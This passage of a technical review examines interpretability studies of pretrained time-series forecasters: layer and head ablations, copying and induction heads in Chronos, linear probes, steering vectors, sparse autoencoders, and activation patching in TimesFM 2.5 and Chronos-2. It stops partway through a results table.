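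To show that a model uses a property it represents, the researcher has to change that property in the representation and check whether the output changes accordingly. Mueller and colleagues do this for addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1 into the tens column. They replace the activations thought to represent the carry with those from a run on 30 plus 47, which has no carry. If the model uses these activations as expected, it should now answer 32 instead of 42. At the best layer, and with features trained for the purpose, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 65% of such tests. The equivalent test for a forecasting model would insert the activations that represent a 24-step cycle into a run on a series with a 48-step cycle. If the model uses them, the peaks in its forecast should move closer together.

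## Do different pretrained forecasters respond alike when the same parts are removed?

Pretrained forecasters respond largely alike when whole layers are removed. Bao and colleagues removed layers, attention heads and MLP blocks from five forecasters. Removing parts of the middle layers did little harm in any model, while the first and last layers mattered much more. The models respond less alike when smaller parts are removed. They differ in which layer's heads can be removed with the least harm and in how much they depend on their MLP blocks, and heads that look alike in two models can have different functions.

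The figures come from the study's February 2026 preprint. Bao and colleagues made the same claims in the abstract they later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, but gave no figures there.

### Five models and two benchmarks

The five models are Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Toto 1.0 and Moirai 1.1. They range from 91 million parameters (Moirai) to 205 million (Chronos-Bolt). TimesFM has 320 attention heads, while Toto and Moirai each have 144.

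Most of the tests used GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for forecasting without further training. It contains about 144,000 series from seven domains, sampled at ten frequencies. Each part of the benchmark is a combination of dataset, frequency and forecast length, and Bao and colleagues took the geometric mean of the errors over all 97 parts.

Chronos generates its forecast one value at a time, which made it too slow for a benchmark of this size. It was tested instead on simulated chaotic systems from the collection that Zhang and Gilpin used in their work on context parroting. A chaotic system follows exact equations, but a tiny error in its starting point soon grows until the forecast is useless. Because Chronos and Toto were tested on different data, any difference in how they respond could come from the data rather than the models.

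The comparison is also uneven because the public versions of Chronos and Chronos-Bolt were trained on GIFT-Eval data, while the other three models were not. Chronos-Bolt might need fewer of its parts to forecast series that were in its training data.

### Whole layers

Bao and colleagues used zero ablation throughout. They removed all the heads in a layer, its MLP block, or both, and did the same for groups of consecutive layers. They measured the change in the forecast's shape as the rank distance between the original and ablated forecasts over the first 64 values, on about 2,000 stretches of history. They set the distance to 1 whenever a forecast was completely flat, so flattening the forecast counts as losing its shape entirely.

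In all five models, removing a whole layer did the least damage when the layer was in the middle and the most when it was at either end. In TimesFM, ablating the heads of layer 0, the first layer, raised MASE by at least 25% on almost all datasets, while ablating all 16 heads of layer 10 left it nearly unchanged on almost all of them.

When only the heads are removed and the MLP blocks stay, the position of the most dispensable layer varies more between models. The layer whose heads can be removed with the least harm is layer 10 of 20 in TimesFM and layer 5 of 12 in Moirai, both close to halfway. In Chronos-Bolt it is layer 2, near the start, and in Toto it is layer 10, the second to last. Toto's four most dispensable sets of heads are in layers 2, 9, 10 and 11. Layer 11 is its last, and removing that whole layer is harmful, so most of the harm probably comes from the layer's MLP block. The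 models therefore match only roughly on Trott's positional axis, and they match better for whole layers than for heads.

Bao and colleagues also examined what the middle layers of Chronos do. They applied the model's output layer to the residual stream after each decoder layer, which gives the forecast that Chronos would make if it stopped there. After the early layers, this forecast often included several possible continuations, some of which did not connect to the end of the history. The middle layers spread the probability more widely, and the last layer concentrated it on one continuation. On 117 stretches of chaotic data, the forecasts did not become more accurate through the middle layers. This method can miss information that a middle layer writes but that is useful only after a later layer has transformed it. The ablations don't have that weakness, and they also suggest that the middle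 layers contribute little to accuracy.

The paper calls these layers redundant, which could mean that their heads duplicate one another or that the forecast hardly needs them. One of its measurements favours the second meaning. For each layer of Chronos, the paper computes how many different directions the heads write in, from 1 if all 12 heads write along the same line to 12 if all their outputs are at right angles. The paper takes the higher values in the middle layers as a further sign of redundancy, but by its own definition they mean that heads there overlap less than heads elsewhere, although entire layers can still resemble each other, as Wiliński and colleagues found. "Dispensable" is therefore a safer word than "redundant" for what the ablations show.

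### Attention as kernel regression

To decide which heads to remove within a layer, Bao and colleagues developed the comparison between attention and kernel regression. It starts from the squared distance between a query $q$ and a key $k_j$:

$$\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k_j\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k_j$$

Solving this for $q\cdot k_j$ and putting the result into the exponential from the attention formula gives three factors:

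$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert q\rVert^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)$$

The factor with $\lVert q\rVert^2$ is the same for every past position, so it cancels when the attention weights are scaled to sum to 1. If all keys have the same length, the factor with $\lVert k_j\rVert^2$ cancels too, and what remains is

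$$w_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_m \exp\!\big(-\lVert q-k_m\rVert^2/2\sqrt d\big)}$$

These are the weights of the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard form of kernel regression.

Suppose that $d$ is 64 and demand in three past hours was 50, 30 and 20 megawatts. If the squared distances from the query to their keys are 0, 16 and 64, the weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the weighted average is 44.3. If the squared distances were ten times larger, the closest hour would get almost all the weight and the head would copy its value of 50. If they were ten times smaller, the average would be 35.2, close to the unweighted mean of 33.3.

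The same head could thus copy or average depending only on how sharply its weights fall off with distance. Zhang and Gilpin show that context parroting is the extreme case of an infinitely narrow kernel, where only the nearest match counts. An infinitely wide kernel averages the whole history. Their kernel compares stretches of the series itself, whereas an attention head compares queries and keys that the model has learned to compute.

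Keys in real models generally differ in length. Bao and colleagues therefore also derive a version without that assumption. The score between the current vector $h_q$ and a past vector $h_j$ is $h_q^\top M h_j$, where $M = W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt d$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition, $M = U S V^\top$, splits the comparison into separate directions, each with a strength $\sigma_r$. With $a = U^\top h_q$ and $b_j = V^\top h_j$, the weights become

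$$w_j \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac12\sum_r \sigma_r b_{jr}^2\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_r \sigma_r (a_r-b_{jr})^2\Big)$$

The right-hand exponential is again a Gaussian kernel, but its width, $1/\sqrt{\sigma_r}$, differs in each direction. A large singular value makes the kernel narrow and therefore the head selective. The left-hand exponential, called the tilt, favours certain past positions whatever the query is. It depends on the data, so the model's weights alone are not enough to calculate it.

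They also prove a bound on how concentrated the attention must be. If the highest-scoring of $C$ positions outscores every other by at least $\gamma$, the others together receive at most $(C-1)e^{-\gamma}$ of the attention weight. With 512 positions and a margin $\gamma$ of 10, this limit is about 2.3%. The proof then relates the margin to the head's largest singular values, provided that each query has one clearly best match. The proof strictly covers only encoder-decoder models such as Chronos.

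### Stable rank and heads@1pp

This theory suggests that one could find the important heads without running the model on any data. Bao and colleagues rank heads by the stable rank of $W_QW_K^\top$, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\sum_r \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

For singular values of (4, 1, 1, 1), the stable rank is 19/16, or about 1.19, because one direction accounts for most of the sum of squares, while for (2, 2, 2, 2) it is 16/4, or 4, because all four directions contribute equally. The researchers expect heads with a low stable rank to be specialized and heads with a high one to do diffuse smoothing, so they usually prefer to remove the high-rank heads first.

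The connection is loose because multiplying a matrix by a constant changes the kernel's width but not the matrix's stable rank. Singular values of (0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) also give 1.19, but the kernel's width in the main direction is then 5 instead of 0.5, so that head could spread its attention widely where the other is selective. The tilt adds more uncertainty, and the authors acknowledge that no ranking based on weights alone can account for it.

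Heads@1pp measures how many heads a layer needs. With the layer's heads put in order, it is the smallest $k$ for which keeping the first $k$ and zero-ablating the rest raises the model's error by no more than 1%. For example, if the full model has a MASE of 0.800, the limit is 0.808. If the model's MASE is 0.807 with four of the layer's heads kept and 0.815 with three, the layer's heads@1pp is 4. The value is 0 if the error stays within the limit with all the layer's heads removed.

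The layers whose heads were easiest to remove all at once also had the lowest heads@1pp. Removing heads from high to low stable rank worked better in several of these layers, but the opposite order worked better in other layers, with no consistent trend by depth. Ranking heads by stable rank needs no data, but the direction of removal and the stopping point were both chosen using results on GIFT-Eval.

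They also compared this method with removing randomly chosen heads from TimesFM, taking the same number from the same layers, as a matched-random control requires. Random removal ruined the forecasts, while removal by stable rank preserved the seasonal cycles, even with 51% of all heads gone. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. However, the comparison uses example forecasts rather than average errors over many random draws, so we can't tell from it how unusual the chosen set is.

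### Removing a quarter to two fifths of the heads

Bao and colleagues used these rankings to remove heads from many layers at once, sometimes along with MLP blocks. The error on GIFT-Eval changed as follows.

| Model | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Change in MASE | Change in CRPS | Datasets with lower MASE (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | +6.12% | +5.86% | 12 |
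| Toto 1.0 | 29% | 0 | +3.54% | +3.60% | 30 |
| Toto 1.0 | 29% | 1 | +8.54% | +8.73% | 13 |
| Toto 1.0 | 43% | 0 | +10.10% | +9.97% | 14 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | +4.24% | +0.19% | 27 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | +10.71% | +6.42% | 11 |

The three models respond similarly to losing just over a quarter of their heads. In Toto, removing 29% means losing about 42 of 144 heads, all from four layers, which leaves only about six heads across those four layers.

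The models respond very differently to losing MLP blocks. Removing one MLP block from Toto, in addition to the heads already removed, adds five percentage points to its error. Removing six MLP blocks and 28% of the heads from Chronos-Bolt increases its error by a total of 4.24%. When only MLP blocks were removed, Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy after losing half of them, while Toto and TimesFM were much more sensitive.

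Bao and colleagues note that Chronos-Bolt is an encoder-decoder while the other two models are decoders, but leave open whether this explains the difference. Three models are too few to tell. Chronos-Bolt also uses shorter patches than the other two and was trained on data from the benchmark. Someone who studied only Chronos-Bolt might conclude that MLP blocks do little in forecasting models generally, which would be wrong for Toto.

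The effects varied a lot between datasets. TimesFM's MASE rose by only 6.12% on average, but it rose by 5% or more on at least 52 of the 97 datasets. With 29% of its heads removed, Toto became more accurate on 30 datasets and did at least 5% worse on at least 26. So a head can be dispensable on average and still matter for particular series. The results also depend on the error measure. By normalized root mean squared error, which gives great weight to a few very large misses, the same ablation made Toto 38% better.

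These increases may also be slightly too low, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose which heads to remove and to measure the damage. Choosing the heads on half of the datasets and testing on the other half would avoid this. It would also directly test whether the same heads are dispensable on new data.

### The heads behind parroting in Chronos

The experiments closest to finding a circuit concern Chronos's tendency to copy from its history. Bao and colleagues recorded how much each cross-attention head attended to each past position as the forecast advanced, and computed the entropy of these weights. They call low-entropy heads, which concentrate on a few positions, "sharp" and high-entropy heads, which spread their attention widely, "diffuse".

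Some sharp heads behaved as copying heads should. Each time the forecast moved forward one step, the position they attended to also moved forward one step. Plotting the attended past positions against the forecast steps gives a diagonal band.

Chronos still copied after losing the 46 most diffuse of its 144 heads (32%). But removing just one sharp head, number 10 in layer 4, made its forecasts for a monthly series and a simulated chaotic system lose their structure. The number of heads removed therefore can't explain the result.

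The effect depends on the series. For a daily solar series, Chronos forecast a nearly constant value, and removing one sharp head did not change it. On a weekly series, the forecast collapsed only after six sharp heads were removed. These results come from individual forecasts, not an average over a benchmark. They show that the model needs head 10 to copy in those cases, but finding one necessary head does not identify a circuit. Activation patching and path patching could show which components supply head 10's queries and keys, which use its output, and whether together they are enough to produce the copy.

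Head 10 of layer 4 is the one head that the paper shows to be necessary for copying, yet it is in the block of middle layers that the paper labels redundant in Chronos. A search for circuits that skipped those layers would have missed it.

### Are these heads induction heads?

Zhang and Gilpin had suggested that several induction heads together could produce context parroting. In an appendix, Bao and colleagues checked which of Chronos's heads are induction heads by giving the model a sequence of 32 random tokens repeated four times. They counted a head as an induction head if it both gave an average of at least 0.3 of its attention to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and raised the correct token's score at least two standard deviations above the vocabulary average.

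Twelve of the 144 cross-attention heads qualified as induction heads and ten as sharp, with only two qualifying as both. This overlap is weak evidence of a connection. Bao and colleagues are right that it is more than chance would give, since two random sets of these sizes would share 0.83 heads on average, but random sets would share two or more about one time in five. With looser cutoffs, 50% to 60% of induction heads could also count as sharp, but the share of sharp heads that were induction heads stayed at around 20% whatever the cutoffs.

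Chronos may still parrot by induction despite this result. The test uses random tokens and exact repeats, but a chaotic or noisy series never repeats exactly, and a head that matches similar stretches could fail the test. Bao and colleagues think it likely that forecasters perform induction in a way the test does not detect. Still, most of the sharp heads in Chronos are not induction heads by the standard definition, so one can't assume that Chronos uses the induction circuit known from language models.

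Zhang and Gilpin did not examine any model's attention heads, so their link between parroting and induction heads remains a conjecture. They also conjecture that language models can forecast time series because induction heads learned from text work on numbers too.

### Copying differs between models

Parroting does not seem to be common to all pretrained forecasters, because their forecasts often don't look like copies. Zhang and Gilpin (ICLR 2026) gave each model 512 values from a chaotic system and had it forecast the next 300. Chronos frequently copied, but TimesFM 2.0, Chronos-Bolt and another forecaster, Time-MoE, tended to underestimate the oscillations and drift towards the average.

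The differences in accuracy were large. Zhang and Gilpin measured how long each forecast remained valid in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Forecasts from the parroting algorithm lasted 2.15 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.68 for Chronos, 1.07 for TimesFM, 0.92 for Time-MoE and 0.79 for Chronos-Bolt. Even Chronos does more than parrot, since it beat the algorithm when the history was short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos continues the local trend in those cases.

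They attribute the contrast to training. Chronos learns to assign probabilities to tokens, which rewards it for keeping several distinct continuations possible. TimesFM and Time-MoE learn to minimize squared error, which favors forecasting an average of the possible futures. Yu (2026), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, likewise reports that choices such as patch size and training objective affect how strongly a model regresses to the mean.

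Chronos and Chronos-Bolt are the best pair for comparing heads because they come from the same company and have the same layout. Bao and colleagues examined the cross-attention heads in a small, 48-million-parameter version of Chronos-Bolt while it forecast a chaotic series. The model had trouble copying from the history and instead repeated a pattern from its own earlier output. It had many more sharp heads than Chronos, but most of them did not move along with the forecast. Several kept attending to one place in the history, around the 85th of 128 patches, and others attended to a special token at the end of the input that contains no data. The heads that did move with the forecast were comparatively diffuse.

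In layer 3, most of the heads that attended to a fixed position could be removed with little effect on the model's forecasts. Removing the head that attended to the special token or the head that copied did the most damage. The two models therefore give a small but direct example of failed transfer. Low entropy helps locate the copying heads in Chronos, but in Chronos-Bolt the same rule would mostly select heads that do not copy. The functional definition of a copying head (attention that moves along with the forecast) does carry over, at least in the one series examined.

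According to its abstract, the paper identifies the specific heads responsible for parroting and seasonality bias. Its evidence on individual copying heads comes from Chronos and, to a lesser extent, Chronos-Bolt. For TimesFM, Toto and Moirai, it shows which heads the forecast does not need, but does not identify a copying head.

### Why dispensable middle layers are not a shared circuit

The pattern of whole-layer damage is still useful because it appeared in all five models, which four companies built with different layouts, patch lengths and training objectives. Someone who wants to make a new forecaster smaller could reasonably begin with its middle layers, since ablating layer 0 may well ruin its forecasts.

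But forecasters with completely different mechanisms could show the same pattern. Suppose one copies from a fixed lag and another uses context parroting. Both need their first layer to prepare the input for later layers, and their last layer to convert the result into a form the output layer can use. Both might also have middle layers that contribute little to the average forecast, in which case their layer ablations would look the same.

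The pattern also appears in language models, which kept most of their performance after losing many heads in earlier studies cited by Bao and colleagues. One simple explanation is that each block adds its output to the residual stream, so removing a block that adds little still lets the other blocks' output through. If transformers in general can lose some parts with little effect, finding such parts in both Toto and TimesFM is weak evidence that the two forecast in the same way.

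The use of zero ablation also limits the conclusions, mainly when it ruins the forecast. Zero ablation is a harsh test, so the results are easier to trust when a model still forecasts well. Ablating layer 0 may ruin the forecast only because it removes a large constant that the layer adds and every later layer relies on. All five models also rescale the residual stream before each block, so removing one large contribution changes the relative size of everything else that the block receives. If mean ablation of layer 0 still raised the error by 25%, that would be stronger evidence that the layer handles information about the particular series.

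An intact model may use a part even if removing it does little harm to the forecast. Bao and colleagues mention that in language models, other heads sometimes compensate for those that researchers remove. A copying head in Toto could therefore be active in every forecast and still count as dispensable, because another head takes over when it is removed.

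## Do the features and steering effects found in one forecaster appear in another?

Ablation shows whether a forecast depends on a component, but not what information the component handles. To find out, researchers look in a forecaster's activations for features, which are properties of the series, such as a rising trend, that the network represents as directions in the residual stream. They can then test a feature by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push the output towards that property.

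Many of the same properties can be read from the activations of different forecasters. The effects of steering these properties vary much more between models, and in some models steering moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

### Blocks of similar layers

Wiliński and colleagues studied MOMENT-Large and the Chronos (8 to 710 million parameters) and Moirai (14 to 311 million) families. They used CKA to measure how similar the activations were between every pair of layers within a model. In the large models, neighbouring layers formed blocks with very similar activations, but the positions of the blocks differed between models. MOMENT-Large and the encoder of Chronos-Large both have 24 layers, but the blocks covered layers 1–5, 9–18 and 19–23 in MOMENT-Large and layers 1–4, 5–9, 10–13 and 15–22 in the Chronos-Large encoder. Moirai-Large had two blocks, one covering about the first third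 of the network and the other the rest. The researchers drew these boundaries by eye.

The pattern did not hold across sizes of the same model either. In the small and base versions of Moirai, only the last layer or two stood out from the others, and nothing in them predicted the two blocks in the large version. Across sizes within a family, the early layers were similar and the later ones increasingly different. A feature found late in a small Chronos model may therefore be elsewhere in a large one, or missing from it.

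A block with high similarity could still be needed for accuracy. Skipping the inner layers of MOMENT-Large's middle block nearly doubled the model's average error when filling in missing electricity values, from 0.372 to 0.716.

### Where trend and periodicity become readable

To locate features, Wiliński and colleagues generated flat lines, rising and falling lines, and sine waves. They trained a linear classifier at each layer and patch to tell two kinds of series apart, then measured the separation with Fisher's ratio:

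$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations for the two kinds of series, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of those activations. The ratio is large when the averages are far apart compared with the spread within each kind.

The ICML paper reports this analysis only for MOMENT-Large. Telling a sine wave from a flat line required patches from the whole series, while the first and last patches were enough to tell a rising line from a falling one. The paper found no specific location where the model separates series by amplitude, possibly because MOMENT rescales its input. An earlier workshop paper, *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models*, reports that MOMENT separates patterns best in its middle layers. The ICML paper rescales its separation ratios to run from 0 to 1, so they show where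 separation is greatest within MOMENT but can't be compared with values from another model.

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, ran the same probes on Chronos and MOMENT. They generated series with seven kinds of structure and trained linear probes to predict the parameters of each, such as the slope of a trend. Most kinds were readable by about the second layer, and the probes improved little after that, but changes in variance became easier to read in deeper layers. Frequencies and stretched or compressed cycles were the hardest to read. The probes had lower errors on Chronos than on MOMENT for every kind of structure.

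An early plateau is compatible with a peak in the middle layers because the two studies measured different things. A probe can reach its lowest error in layer 2 while the averages for two kinds of series keep moving apart in later layers.

Pandey and colleagues also tested series that combine two structures. In Chronos, the sum of the activations for two simple series pointed in almost the same direction as the activations for their combination, with cosine similarities near 1. But probes trained on the simple series did worse on the combinations. Both results could occur if all the activations share a large common part. If that part has length 10 and the part specific to each series has length 1, any two activation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even when their specific parts are unrelated. The probe result is therefore better evidence of whether a feature is preserved when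 series are combined.

In the broadest comparison, *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) probed nine forecasters with the same synthetic series. It scored each probe by dividing the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values by the correlation that a statistical estimate could reach given the type of series and its noise level. The median score across the seven types of series and nine models was 0.98.

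The scores for trend slope give little evidence of what the models learned, because a linear probe could already recover the slope almost perfectly from the raw series, and the networks only had to preserve it. The scores for the speed at which a series returns to its average are better evidence. A linear probe could not recover this speed at all from the raw values, but probes on the activations scored between 0.90 and 0.97 in all nine models. A linear probe on the raw values could not recover frequency either. In seven models, probes recovered frequency best from activations past the midpoint of the network, but the best scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

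### When the forecast ignores a readable property

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the forecasts respond to these properties. They generated pairs of 256-value histories with the same random noise that differed in only one property, such as slope. Since they knew the rule behind each series, they also knew how the next 16 values should differ. They measured the response as

$$u = \frac{\langle \Delta \hat y, \Delta y\rangle}{\lVert \Delta y\rVert^2}$$

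where $\Delta y$ is the difference between the two true futures and $\Delta \hat y$ is the difference between the two forecasts, each with its own average subtracted. If one future climbs by one extra unit per step but its forecast climbs by only half a unit more, $u$ is 0.5. If the forecast falls by half a unit more, $u$ is −0.5. The researchers divided these values by those of a reference forecast that knew the type of series, so a score of 1 means a response of the expected size.

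The results for trend and for frequency in a sine wave were as follows.

| Model | Slope: probe score | Slope: forecast response | Frequency: probe score | Frequency: forecast response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Toto 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
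| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Eight of the nine models have an almost perfect probe score for slope, but their responses range from 0.92 to −0.82. In Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL, a steeper rise in the history makes the forecast tilt downwards. A model whose forecasts drift back towards the average of the history would behave like this, because a steeper rise ends further above that average. Zhang and Gilpin saw such a drift in Time-MoE's forecasts of chaotic systems, though nobody has shown that it explains the downward tilt here.

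TimesFM-3 has the lowest probe score for slope but the response closest to 1. It follows trends slightly better than the older TimesFM 2.5, so its lower probe score does not show that it lost this ability. Nonlinear probes also failed to recover the missing slope information, so the slope must reach the forecast in a form that neither kind of probe could read, or by a route outside the probed activations.

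The probes are more informative for frequency. Models with higher probe scores tend to respond more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine models, but none reaches two thirds of the expected response.

### Steering MOMENT and Chronos

Wiliński and colleagues used the same method to steer both MOMENT and Chronos. They ran many flat series and many sine waves through a model, took the median activations for each group, and subtracted one from the other. This gave a steering vector $S_i$ for each layer $i$. They then gave the model a flat series and changed its activations at every layer:

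$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda S_i$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. With steering, both models produced a wavy output from a flat input. A vector calculated from rising lines produced an upward trend, and an equal mixture of the two vectors produced a rising wave. The change had to be applied to all tokens, since changing a single token did not have the intended effect. The researchers tried real heartbeat recordings only with MOMENT, where steering changed the predicted class of all 30 samples from normal to abnormal.

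The method therefore works in two forecasters with different tokens, layouts and training objectives. The steering strength did not carry over, since a $\lambda$ of 1 worked for MOMENT but Chronos needed about 0.1. The outputs also differed, because MOMENT was reconstructing its input series and Chronos was forecasting. The researchers calculated each model's steering vectors from that model's own activations. A vector from MOMENT could not be added directly to Chronos, because it has one part for each patch, whereas Chronos has one token for each value.

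In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in Toto and Chronos. While a model processed a calm period, they replaced the statistical moments of its activations (such as the mean and variance) with those from a historical market crash. They also found that activation vectors were longer for more severe shocks, and concluded that the models represent how severe an event is. But the vectors might be longer only because the input varies more.

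Successful steering shows that editing activations can change the forecast in a chosen way, but the model may never produce those activations itself. Yang and colleagues tested this. For each pair of histories, they calculated a small change to the activations that should make the forecast respond correctly. They found a layer where this worked for every combination of model and series type, with a median response of 1.00. They then compared the calculated change with the natural change in activations when the history itself changed, and the median cosine similarity was only 0.028. About 99.6% of the natural change's squared length was in directions that have almost no immediate effect on the forecast.

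The calculated changes also needed only a few directions in the residual stream. When the researchers shuffled the targets, so that each series received the target of another, the changes needed the same number of directions in 51 of 63 cases. Needing only a few directions is therefore a sign that forecasts are easy to edit, not that the model has a compact feature for each property.

Using one fixed direction per property worked poorly, with a median response of 0.23, while directions predicted from each series' own activations reached 0.58. A single steering vector resembles the fixed direction, although Wiliński and colleagues added theirs at every layer and this test changed only one layer. Periodicity steering in MOMENT and Chronos is therefore good evidence that both models can be made to produce a wave, but only weak evidence that they normally forecast waves by the same mechanism.

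### Sparse features in Chronos

The studies so far looked for properties that the researchers had chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from the activations. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, the 710-million-parameter version of the original Chronos. Each one rewrites an activation vector $x$ of 1,024 numbers as

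$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has 8,192 entries, one for each feature in the dictionary, and TopK sets all but the 64 largest to zero. The second equation uses those 64 features to reconstruct the original vector.

Mishra ablated each feature by setting its entry in $z$ to zero and putting the reconstructed vector back into the model, then measured how much the CRPS increased. He did this for 64 features at each of three encoder blocks, plus 200 in a larger run at the last block. All 392 ablations used one model and one benchmark, ETT, which contains measurements from electricity transformers.

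| Encoder block (of 0–23) | Features ablated | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature he tested, because every ablation made the forecast worse. Most of the increase in error probably came instead from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which damages the forecast whichever feature is missing. In the larger run, all 200 ablations had nearly the same effect, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. If each feature contributed about 2.4, removing many together should have made a large difference, but when he removed up to 200 from the same block, the CRPS stayed flat, going from 3.59 to 3.58. Comparing each ablation with a reconstruction that keeps every feature would remove the reconstruction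 error.

A constant reconstruction error cannot explain the effect of 38.61 at block 11, because the median effect there was only 1.26. Removing 64 features together also raised the CRPS there from 2.61 to 25.32. But some of the extreme values may be noise, because the runs at blocks 5 and 11 used only 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. At block 23, the same small setup gave effects as large as 11.65, while no effect in the larger run exceeded 2.44.

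The surprising improvement at the last block is also uncertain. Removing 64 features there lowered the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73, but the improvement almost disappeared in the larger run. Mishra suggests that some of these features help with other kinds of data but worsen forecasts on ETT.

He also labelled features by how closely their activity followed known properties of synthetic series. At block 11, 1,024 features matched upward jumps in level and only 45 matched seasonality, while 1,439 matched seasonality at the last block. From this he infers that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns. But the inference compares whole blocks, and he ablated only 64 of block 11's 8,192 features. If those 64 were typical, only about eight were upward-jump features. Ablating equal numbers of jump and seasonality features in the same block would test the inference more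 directly.

The middle encoder can be important even though Bao and colleagues found that middle layers are dispensable. Skipping a layer removes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, while changing the stream after block 11 can also destroy information that all the earlier layers added and the later layers need. This difference can also explain why, in the same model and on the same benchmark, Wiliński and colleagues could skip layers 11 and 12 of Chronos-Large and barely change its MASE on hourly ETT series, from 0.776 to 0.778. The feature behind the 38.61 may come from a much earlier layer.

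### Do sparse features match between forecasters?

*TimeSAE* applies sparse autoencoders to MOMENT-Large. Only about 0.1% of its features are active at a time, compared with 0.8% in the Chronos study. Together the features account for 79% of the variance in the activations. Increasing or decreasing certain features shifted the forecasts in a predictable, roughly linear way. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* also reports sparse features that correspond to coherent patterns over time. (Another paper called *TimeSAE* uses sparse autoencoders to explain black-box time-series models.)

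These results suggest that sparse autoencoders can find recognizable features in more than one forecaster, but not that the features match. The abstract of *TimeSAE* does not give the depth of its features, and the abstract of *Finding the Zeitgeist* names neither layers nor models, so the abstracts don't show whether the two studies found similar features at similar depths.

The methods make features hard to match even where the depth is known. Feature numbers are as arbitrary as head numbers, so knowing that the feature with the largest effect in Chronos is number 4616 doesn't help locate its counterpart in MOMENT. A label such as "seasonality" depends on the test series and on the cutoff for a match. A dictionary that allows fewer active features may combine properties that another keeps separate. Mishra removed features and measured the damage, while *TimeSAE* adjusted them and measured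 the shift, so their effect sizes are not comparable. To match features, a researcher could run the same series through both models, look for pairs of features that activate on the same series, and then intervene on both in the same way.

### Patching TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, come closest to running one intervention on two forecasters. Most of the paper is about how accuracy depends on model size and history length, but they also wanted to know whether a model extracts a rule from a long history and keeps it in its activations, from which they could transfer it to another series.

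They generated series from rules with two opposite versions. In the simplest,

$$x_t = s\,a\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;\epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is random noise, $a$ is between 0.15 and 0.3, and $s$ is either +1 or −1. If $a$ is 0.3 and the last value is 2, the best forecast of the next value is 0.6 under one version and −0.6 under the other. Another rule used the value from eight steps back, and the last used only the sign of the previous value. The researchers chose the final 96 values so that they left real doubt about $s$, and kept them identical under both versions. A model that saw more of the history could work out which version applied. Both TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 did forecast more accurately when the history grew from 96 to 2,048 values.

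To capture the rule, Dai and colleagues used four other series that followed it as donors. For each donor, they recorded the residual stream once with 512 values of history and once with only the last 96, then subtracted the second recording from the first. The average difference is the donor vector. In the transfer test, they gave the model only 96 values of a new series and added the donor vector. In the recovery test, they gave the model all 512 values but replaced the activations at the chosen place with those from the 96-value run, which removed what the longer history had contributed there. They then added the donor vector to see whether the lost accuracy returned.

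In TimesFM, the intervention changed the output of the sixth block at the last three tokens, which cover the final 96 values. Chronos-2 has shorter patches, so the same values take up six tokens. Blocks 3, 6 and 9 were tried on separate development data, and block 6 was chosen, with the donor vector multiplied by 1.5.

The controls for the donor vectors were vectors from donors that followed the opposite version of the rule, random vectors of the same length, and vectors from donors with shuffled earlier values. The errors below are relative to the best possible forecast.

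| Model and test | Without donor vector | Same rule | Opposite rule | Random vector | Shuffled history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5, transfer | 0.278 | 0.257 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.268 |
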